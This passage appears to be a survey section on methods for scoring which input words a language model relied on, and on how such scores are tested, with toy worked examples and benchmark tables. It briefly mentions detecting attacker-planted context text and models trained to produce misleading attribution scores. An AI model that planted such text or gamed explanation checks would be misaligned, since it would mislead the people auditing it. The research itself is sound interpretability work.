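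Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig proposed for language models in 2022, explains why a model preferred one token to another. The target is the difference between the two tokens' logits, so effects that the tokens share cancel out. Suppose a model is judging a review, and the word "film" raises the logits of both "positive" and "negative" by 2 because it makes any verdict more likely. "Film" gets a score of 2 when the target is the logit of "positive" alone, and 0 when the target is the difference.

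The scores depend on which alternative the user picks. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three other token pairs for each of 12 model errors in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. On average, 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

### Influence that passes through the answer

Suppose the prompt is "The film was not bad. Would you recommend it?" and the model first writes "positive" or "negative", then "yes" or "no". The toy model's score is the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative". The full prompt has a score of +1, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.73. Removing "not" lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Suppose also that the second token depends only on the first, and that "yes" has a probability of 0.95 after "positive" and 0.05 after "negative".

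The model writes "positive yes". The table shows what happens to three possible targets when the program deletes "not".

| Target | Probability with "not" | Probability without "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes", with "positive" kept fixed | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| the whole response "positive yes" | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| "yes", after either first token | 0.71 | 0.16 |

With "positive" kept fixed, "not" gets a score of 0, although it largely determined the answer. Scoring the whole response shows the effect of "not", but it would do so even if "yes" did not depend on "positive". The last row measures the full effect on the answer. To calculate it, the program has to consider every text the model could have written before "yes". Here that means two tokens, but for a page of reasoning the program could only sample some of the possible texts.

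### Removing sentences from the prompt

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapted LIME to long responses. It usually scores whole sentences of the context, which is the set of documents the user supplies with a question. Unlike LIME, it treats all subsets of sentences as equally likely and weights them equally. The linear model predicts log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response, because this quantity can take any value. For a long response, p is tiny, so this is almost equal to log p.

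The method fits the linear model with Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. This helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 shortened contexts were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. A linear model would fit less well if two sentences stated the same fact and either one was enough, as with "excellent" and "superb".

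Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sentences in the context that led the model to make a statement from those that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence led to the claim without supporting it. If the claim came from the model's training instead, no sentence should score highly. They tested their method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using question answering and news summaries. Keeping only the most relevant sentences and asking again improved the models' answers, and the scores also helped detect text that an attacker had planted in the context. However, the method keeps the earlier part of the response fixed when explaining a statement, so it has the same limitation as the first row of the table above.

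Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace a prompt token instead of deleting it. The score is

log [p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unknown)].

As in input marginalization, the denominator is a weighted average over the tokens that could fill the gap, but Shilpika and colleagues take the weights from the model they are explaining instead of from BERT. Because that model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, they use Bayes' rule to account for the words after the gap. For example, suppose that "bad" has a probability of 0.2 in its position and that any other word lowers the toy score to −1. The average probability of "positive" is then 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.36, and "bad" gets a score of log(0.73/0.36), or about 0.7. They examined eight models on only seven prompts.

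### Models that return only text

Both of these methods need token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. One option is to delete sentences, ask for new answers and measure how much the text changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* includes a version of LIME that does this, but its main method avoids querying the model for every explanation. It trains two small networks on the model's past prompts and responses:

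1. The surrogate learns to give a low number, called an energy, to a prompt and response that belong together. For contrast, it also sees responses by people or other models, and parts of prompts paired with parts of the wrong responses.
2. The interpreter receives a prompt, a response and the response sentence to explain, and learns to select prompt sentences. Training rewards it when the selected sentences have a low energy with the target sentence and the others have a high one, and penalizes it for selecting too many.

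The whole system has 181 million parameters, and the interpreter explains a response in one pass without querying the original model. The researchers also asked five language models to rate how important each prompt sentence was to GPT-4o mini's answers to questions from a conversational dataset. The interpreter's top choice had one of the two highest ratings in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the rating model. Agreement was lowest with the ratings from GPT-4o mini itself.

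This agreement is evidence of plausibility, since the language models that gave the ratings may not be able to identify what caused an answer either. The method learns from many examples which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, but it never tests what the model would have written without a given sentence, so it could miss an unusual cause in a particular case. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes its approach as observational, not causal.

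### Adding up paths

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It starts with any method that, for each generated token, can score all the earlier tokens, including those the model wrote. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

In the example, leave-one-out scores of 3 and 2 for "positive" become 0.6 for "not" and 0.4 for "bad". Suppose the scores for "yes" are 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "recommend". CAGE passes the 0.8 back to the words that produced "positive":

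| Prompt word | Direct influence on "yes" | Influence through "positive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "bad" | 0 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "recommend" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |

Methods that use only direct scores would discard the 0.8, leaving "recommend" as the only important word. For longer responses, influence can pass through many generated tokens. If the matrix A holds all the direct scores, A² holds the influence over paths of two steps, A³ over three, and so on. Tokens can influence only later ones, so the series ends, and its sum is

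A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz applied CAGE to five scoring methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored sentences instead of tokens to reduce computation. They then masked prompt sentences from most to least important and measured how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE did better than direct scores in every comparison, by an average of 11% on fact-listing and multi-step questions and 16% on math problems.

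They also added irrelevant sentences to the math problems and checked whether the scores covered all the original ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. But this measure accepts any score from 0.5 to 1.5 times what each original sentence would get if the original sentences shared the total equally. If original and irrelevant sentences alternate, as they do in the paper's example, giving every sentence the same score would achieve perfect coverage. Some of the gain may therefore come from CAGE spreading its scores more evenly.

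Rescaling also has a drawback, because the prompt's scores always add up to 1 for each generated token, even if the model relied mainly on knowledge from training. CAGE drops negative scores, so it can't show that a word opposed the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the explanations considerably less faithful, because positive and negative influences cancel out along the paths.

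Scoring each generated token separately is very slow when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, developed FlashTrace, which scores a whole span of the response together. Much of the importance then falls on the model's own reasoning, so FlashTrace traces the important parts of that reasoning back in turn, with each such step called a hop. In tests on finding information in long texts and on multi-step reasoning, FlashTrace was more than 130 times faster than existing methods, and even a single hop made the scores more faithful.

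### Explaining a change in the whole response

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores prompt tokens for their effect on the whole response, including its reasoning. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a reference in which the end-of-text token replaces every prompt token being scored. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. The scores can be negative, and they add up exactly to the change.

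An ordinary gradient can't guarantee this, because it describes only very small changes. Like DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, DeltaTrace instead uses the average slope between the two runs, which is the change in an operation's output divided by the change in its input.

When the model multiplies two quantities that both change between the two runs, such as attention weights and value vectors, DeltaTrace uses the average of each quantity over the runs. For the toy model with a reference of zeros, n and b both average ½. The slope for "not" is −1 + 4 × ½ = 1 and the slope for "bad" is −2 + 4 × ½ = 0, so the scores match the Shapley values.

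The method takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however long the response is. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds in total, compared with 12.2 for FlashTrace with one hop. Liang and colleagues also compared seven methods on 1,243 examples by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how quickly the response became less probable. The table shows some of the results, with lower numbers being better.

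| Task | Perturbation | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Multi-step questions (MoreHopQA) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Math problems (MATH) | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Finding the values of eight keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

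DeltaTrace had the best result on 10 of the 13 tasks, but the test may favor it because replacing tokens with the end-of-text token is the same change that DeltaTrace explains. Checking whether the top-scoring text included the annotated evidence avoids this problem. On HotpotQA, DeltaTrace found all the supporting sentences in 85% of the examples, compared with 75% for FlashTrace and 88% for AttnLRP.

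Explaining the whole response avoids tracing paths, because the effect of "not" on "positive" is already part of the target, but the scores mix effects on the final answer with effects on every other part of the reasoning. If the user selects only the answer as the target, DeltaTrace keeps the reasoning text fixed and can miss the influence that passed through it.

### Second-order terms

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain one generated token at a time. HETA's score for a prompt token is

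M × (½S + ½I).

M is the token's share of the attention flowing to the target position, adjusted for the lengths of the value vectors. I measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when the program masks the token. S comes from second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. Pramanik and colleagues include S to detect important words whose gradients are small because of saturation.

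Second derivatives don't always solve this problem. One of the paper's examples is log(1 + eᶻ) when z is very negative. At z = −5, its gradient and second derivative are both only about 0.007. The formula for S also leaves out second derivatives that involve two different tokens. In the toy model, those are the only ones that aren't zero, so S would be 0 for both "not" and "bad" even though the two words interact.

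HETA nevertheless scored far higher than nine other methods in tests on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With GPT-J, on prompts that separate related words with distracting sentences, it scored 10.3 on one measure of faithfulness, while no other method exceeded 2.1. Removing any of its three parts lowered its scores.

Another test combined part of a story with a science passage and checked whether the scores fell on the evidence for a science question. HETA scored between 4.3 and 5.1, and the next-best method between 3.4 and 3.8. But Pramanik and colleagues define this measure as a difference between two shares of a total of 1, so it can't exceed 1. The published numbers must use some other scale, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that HETA is slower and uses more memory than other methods, especially on long texts. For the 70-billion-parameter model,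 they calculated second derivatives in only the last six layers.

### Explaining real mistakes

Tan and colleagues tested whether attribution helps explain the errors that Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters made on standard benchmarks for math, coding, instruction following and tool use. The tool-use prompts averaged over 12,000 tokens.

For each error, the researchers looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have let the model continue correctly. Four language models suggested which token was wrong, and people checked their suggestions. AttnLRP then divided the logit difference between the two tokens among the words of the input. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel plan without commas, but the model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, and it did in the 4-billion-parameter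 model but not in the smaller model that made the mistake.

The researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the errors, depending on the benchmark. The most common obstacle was that they couldn't find a single replacement token that led to a correct answer. Contrastive attribution therefore didn't apply to most of the errors, including many that may have built up over several steps.

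Word scores didn't help explain 23 of 57 suitable errors in instruction following, coding and math. Tan and colleagues then traced how relevance moved between hidden states, which explained some of these errors but left a substantial share of the math errors unexplained. In one, the model had written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. The cause was probably in how the model did the calculation, which word scores can't show.

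Deciding whether the scores explain an error also takes judgment. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After they discussed the categories, their agreement on coding errors rose to 88%. The most common explanation was that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. But a low score could also mean that AttnLRP had failed to detect the word's influence.

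A separate test on 60 errors measured how many of the top-scoring tokens the program had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Errors changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 2.0 | 100% |
| Plain gradients | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Both versions of LRP found influential words faster than plain gradients did, and the two versions differed only slightly. The comparison did not include masking randomly chosen tokens, so it doesn't show how easily that would have changed the prediction. A changed prediction also counted even if the new token was wrong.

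## How can importance scores be tested, and which methods do best?

Tan and colleagues compared methods on 60 of Qwen3's errors by masking the top-scoring tokens and checking whether the model changed its choice. Most tests of importance scores work in a similar way. Researchers usually don't know which words a model relied on, so they can't mark the scores right or wrong directly. Instead, they can remove the top-scoring words, retrain the model without them, or plant evidence in the training data so that they know in advance which words should score highest. No family of methods does best on all of these tests.

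### Removing the rationale or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The average text ranges from 16 tokens in one dataset to nearly 5,000 in another. Comparing a model's rationales with the human ones measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark uses two differences in probability:

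comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted from the full text. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers p, and sufficiency close to zero, because the rationale alone gives about the same p as the full text. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. If a method scores every word, researchers often compute each measure with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale, then average the results.

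In the toy model, scores of +1, 0, −1 and −2 correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12 that the review is positive. The table shows both measures for four possible rationales for "The film was not bad".

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "not" | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
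| "bad" | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| "film" | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

"Not bad" has perfect sufficiency but lower comprehensiveness than either word alone, because removing both words leaves a neutral text, while removing just one leaves a negative text. Sufficiency can also mislead, since "film" scores better than "not" even though the model ignores "film". This happens because "film" alone is neutral and "not" alone is negative.

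Like leave-one-out, comprehensiveness also fails to detect the importance of redundant words, so "excellent" alone would get 0 in a review that also contains "superb". *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the same weakness in removal tests.

Sufficiency also depends on how a model reacts to losing the surrounding words, as Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*. They gave every model the same human rationales, drawn from six datasets. Average sufficiency was generally positive for BERT and generally negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. A negative value means that the model is more confident when it sees only the rationale. In one example, a model gave the phrase "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive than the whole sentence. Differences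 in sufficiency between models may therefore come more from the models than from the explanations.

### Why removal tests favor removal methods

When a rationale has only one word, its comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score, as long as both use the model's probability and fill the gap in the same way. No other method can then score higher than leave-one-out on this test. With longer rationales, another method might score higher because the words may interact, but leave-one-out and comprehensiveness still measure similar things. If the shortened texts are off-distribution, they can distort both in the same direction, and the test won't reveal the error.

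Value Zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero, so that other positions receive nothing from it through attention, and measures how much their hidden states change. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) similarly argue that this method should in theory be the upper bound in tests that delete tokens and measure the change in probability. They therefore recorded how often the predicted class changed, which they expected to weaken this advantage.

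Developers can also train a model to produce misleading scores, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*.

### Removing words partially

Ordinary removal treats all the words in a rationale alike, even if one has a much higher score than another. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) proposed removing part of each word's embedding instead. If "not" has an importance of 0.8, soft comprehensiveness randomly sets an average of 80% of the numbers in its embedding to zero, and soft sufficiency sets an average of 20% to zero.

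To evaluate the measures, Zhao and Aletras paired each method's explanation with random scores for the same text and calculated how often the method's explanation was rated more faithful under each measure. The rate was 39% for ordinary comprehensiveness and 35% for ordinary sufficiency, compared with 53% and 46% for the soft versions. Some of the low figures may come from ties, which count against the method's explanation. The comparison also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

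The choice of measure also changed the ranking. DeepLIFT ranked first of the five methods under soft comprehensiveness, beating random scores 56% of the time, but fourth under ordinary comprehensiveness, at 37%.

A later version of the soft measures keeps or removes whole tokens at random according to their scores. Huang and Chan found that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, so it can do well on sufficiency without identifying the right words. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores came second out of eight methods on soft sufficiency.

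Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores to a single power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would keep half the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which would keep about 36%. The words' importance ranking stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve as the final measure.

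### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. For text, it works in three steps:

1. Use the method to score the words in every training and test example.
2. Remove the highest-scoring words, for example the top 10%, from each example.
3. Train a new model on the shortened texts and measure its accuracy.

One test removes the words that a method scores as most important, trains a new model on the shortened texts, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the method found useful words. Because the new model was trained on shortened texts, such texts are no longer off-distribution for it.

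However, Zhou and colleagues point out that ROAR can reject a correct explanation. Suppose every positive review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and the original model uses only "excellent". A faithful method gives "excellent" the highest score. When that word is removed, the new model can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate, so the test suggests that "excellent" didn't matter. ROAR measures whether the removed words contained information that the remaining text lacks, but a model may rely on words whose information also appears elsewhere in the text.

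Hsia and colleagues note that ROAR, like training on masked text, changes the model being explained. The positions of the removed words may also reveal the label. If a method removes words from different places in positive and negative reviews, the retrained model could learn to predict the label from those positions, much as a predictor can in a degenerate rationale model.

### Planting the evidence

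Zhou and colleagues altered a dataset so that they knew what a model had to rely on:

1. Give each example a new label at random, so that its original content no longer predicts the label.
2. Add a feature that depends on the new label.
3. Train a model on the altered data. If its accuracy is well above 50%, it must be using the added feature.
4. Check how much of the importance falls on that feature.

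For text, they used 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles, which were 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. The network may have passed information about the articles to other positions before the attention layer, which would fit the earlier findings about recurrent classifiers.

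In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. One model's attention fell almost entirely on the informative articles, but this did not happen again when the researchers retrained it. Some models gave the uninformative articles a larger share of attention than their share of the words.

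Zhou and colleagues also trained the REINFORCE and HardKuma rationale models to select a fixed share of words, then tested them. In the first version of the test, both made nearly perfect selections, except that at the lowest share the HardKuma model tended to select the first few words of each review, although these included some articles. In the harder version, both models, especially the REINFORCE model, missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had influenced the prediction.

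The tests of gradients, LIME and SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) used only images. The task was to tell similar birds apart, and the planted features included watermarks and blurring. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69% of the importance inside the altered area, even though that area covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, although the absence was just as informative about the label.

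In 2022, Bastings and colleagues applied a similar test to post hoc methods for text. They planted words that gave away the label and checked whether the methods ranked those words highest for BERT and LSTM classifiers. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on the simplest planted words. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

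These tests can evaluate scores without removing words, so they don't favor leave-one-out in the way comprehensiveness does. But they show only whether a method can find an obvious cue that the model has to use, whereas models trained on ordinary text can combine many weak cues. Even with planted evidence, the correct score for each word is uncertain. In the simpler test, for example, all the grammatical articles in a review were the same, so a model could have relied on just one of them.

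### Comparisons across families

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues compared methods from several families on text classifiers with different architectures. Gradient-based methods did best overall, but Zhao and Aletras cite the study as evidence that no single method is consistently more faithful than the others.

Huang and Chan compared methods on newer models that write text from left to right. They used two datasets of film reviews, one of yes-or-no questions, and two that required longer answers. The table shows each method's average result when every method retains the same share of words. Higher numbers are better for both measures. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with the similarity scores that attention uses.

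| Method | Sufficiency: Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B | Comprehensiveness: Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradients | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
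| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.590 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.370 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

On sufficiency, every method beat random scores, but the methods differed little from one another, and the best one varied with the model and the task. On Llama 8B, attention did best on long film reviews, Value Zeroing on short ones, plain gradients on the yes-or-no questions, and integrated gradients on questions about stories.

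On comprehensiveness, random scores beat at least two established methods on each model. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on every model, but its lead on Llama 8B came from the yes-or-no questions, where results were several times larger than on some other tasks. Without that dataset, attention and Value Zeroing would average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM 0.55. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model, while most other methods used default settings.

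The best method depended on the measure. When Huang and Chan deleted tokens in order of importance and counted how often the answer changed, Value Zeroing did best on Llama 8B and attention did best on Mistral. When they added tokens back in the same order, DeepLIFT and plain gradients did best.

The methods differed much more clearly in running time. On Llama 8B, scoring a long film review took about 0.3 seconds with attention or Grad-ELLM, 0.6 with gradient times input, 6.5 with integrated gradients and 45 with Value Zeroing.

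Nourbakhsh and colleagues reached a different ranking with their translation test, where a student model uses another model's importance scores. The table shows the student's results from multiplying these importance scores by its own attention scores, which was generally the best of four ways to combine them. Results are in BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference. The importance scores came from Marian-MT and the larger mBART, and all translations were into English.

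| Source of scores | Marian-MT: German | French | Arabic | mBART: German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Gradients times hidden states | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
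| Plain gradients | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |

The ranking is fairly stable across languages, but the results depend on how the scores are combined and where they are added. For German, attention scores from mBART raised BLEU from 26.1 to 39.0 when combined by multiplication, but slightly lowered it when combined in the other three ways. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest this was because mBART's attention heavily weighted the last source token. All of these results come from adding the scores to the part of the student that reads the source sentence. Adding them to the part that links the source to the translation usually worked less well.

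Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated the scores using the correct translation, and the student received them during testing too. The scores could therefore contain information about the answer, so the large gains don't mean that the explanations would improve a translation system in use. The researchers acknowledge this and use BLEU only to compare methods.

They also trained a separate transformer to predict each method's scores from a sentence and its translation. The more accurately it predicted a method's highest scores, the more that method helped the student. This suggests that the test favors scores that a transformer can easily reproduce. That may explain why attention did so well here after barely beating chance on the planted articles, although those experiments also used a different kind of model.

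### What disagreement means

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues called these conflicts the "disagreement problem". Besides measuring the low correlations between methods mentioned earlier, they interviewed data scientists and found that many used rules of thumb to choose between conflicting explanations.

Methods define importance differently, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. They can also share a flaw, so agreement doesn't prove that they are faithful. For example, leave-one-out and gradient times input both miss redundant words.

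Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a more fundamental limit on methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs. For flexible types of model, including neural networks, these methods' scores can be no better than random guessing at answering some questions about how the model behaves. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem too broadly, as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement unavoidable.

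For example, suppose two models each take a single feature, x. Model A outputs x and model B outputs 3x − 2x². With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for x in both models. But at x = 1, the slope is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, so a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. A user can't tell from the score which will happen.

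These scores still divide up the output as intended, so the theorem doesn't make them useless. The proof shows that misleading cases exist, but not how often they occur in trained models. It also doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as plain gradients, which would distinguish models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what to find out about a model. Running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs may then answer that question better than a general-purpose importance score.

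### How people read the highlights

People can misread even a faithful score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with words highlighted in shades of red. Darker shades represented greater importance to a model. For each sentence, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

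The shade of the highlighting had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words had a larger colored area. Words with strong positive or negative meanings also got higher ratings, which suggests that people confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a highlighted period only 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. Such confusion is a serious problem for debugging, where the aim is often to find a model that relies on something a person would ignore.

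Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose as the experiment went on. A second study, with German sentences and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and the order in which people saw the sentences. A third study used real scores from integrated gradients and again found an effect of word length. Showing the scores as bars instead of colored backgrounds removed that effect.

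Experts may understand a highlight correctly and still reject it as a reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then extracted rationales with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the prediction when only the rationale remains and weakens it when the rationale is removed. ISR tries several importance methods and rationale lengths for each text, then picks the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most.

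The table compares them with three simpler ways of choosing words. The first two columns show each change in probability relative to the effect of blanking out the whole text. The last two show the classifier's F1 score on the rationale alone (higher is better) and on the rest of the text (lower is better).

| Method | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | F1, rationale only | F1, rationale removed |
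|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

MaRC had the strongest results on the two faithfulness measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but it searches for rationales with these properties. ISR also selects for something close to comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency was barely better than that of random words. Attention was close to random on both measures, but its rationales led to the most accurate predictions. In a ROAR test, attention did best and ISR outperformed MaRC.

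A legal expert then judged the rationales for ten cases that involved the right to a fair trial or to private and family life. The expert saw only the extracted text and decided whether it supported finding a violation and whether it was sufficient to find one. ISR's rationales failed both tests in nine cases, and MaRC's did in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or parts of dates. Another expert, who knew that the court had found a violation, had selected rationales for the same cases from the facts alone. These were mostly whole paragraphs or long passages, but they contained fewer words in total than MaRC's, and the judging expert found them far more sufficient.

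Namazov and colleagues also asked three language models to judge the rationales. The best agreement with the expert was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The study had too few cases to show whether a language model could replace the expert.

The expert judged plausibility, so the verdict doesn't contradict the faithfulness scores. The classifier may really have relied on dates and broken phrases, in which case the rationales revealed a flaw that should keep courts from using it. Or the extraction methods may have found fragments whose removal happened to disrupt the classifier. Removing random fragments had 45% of the effect of blanking out the whole text, so the second explanation is hard to rule out.
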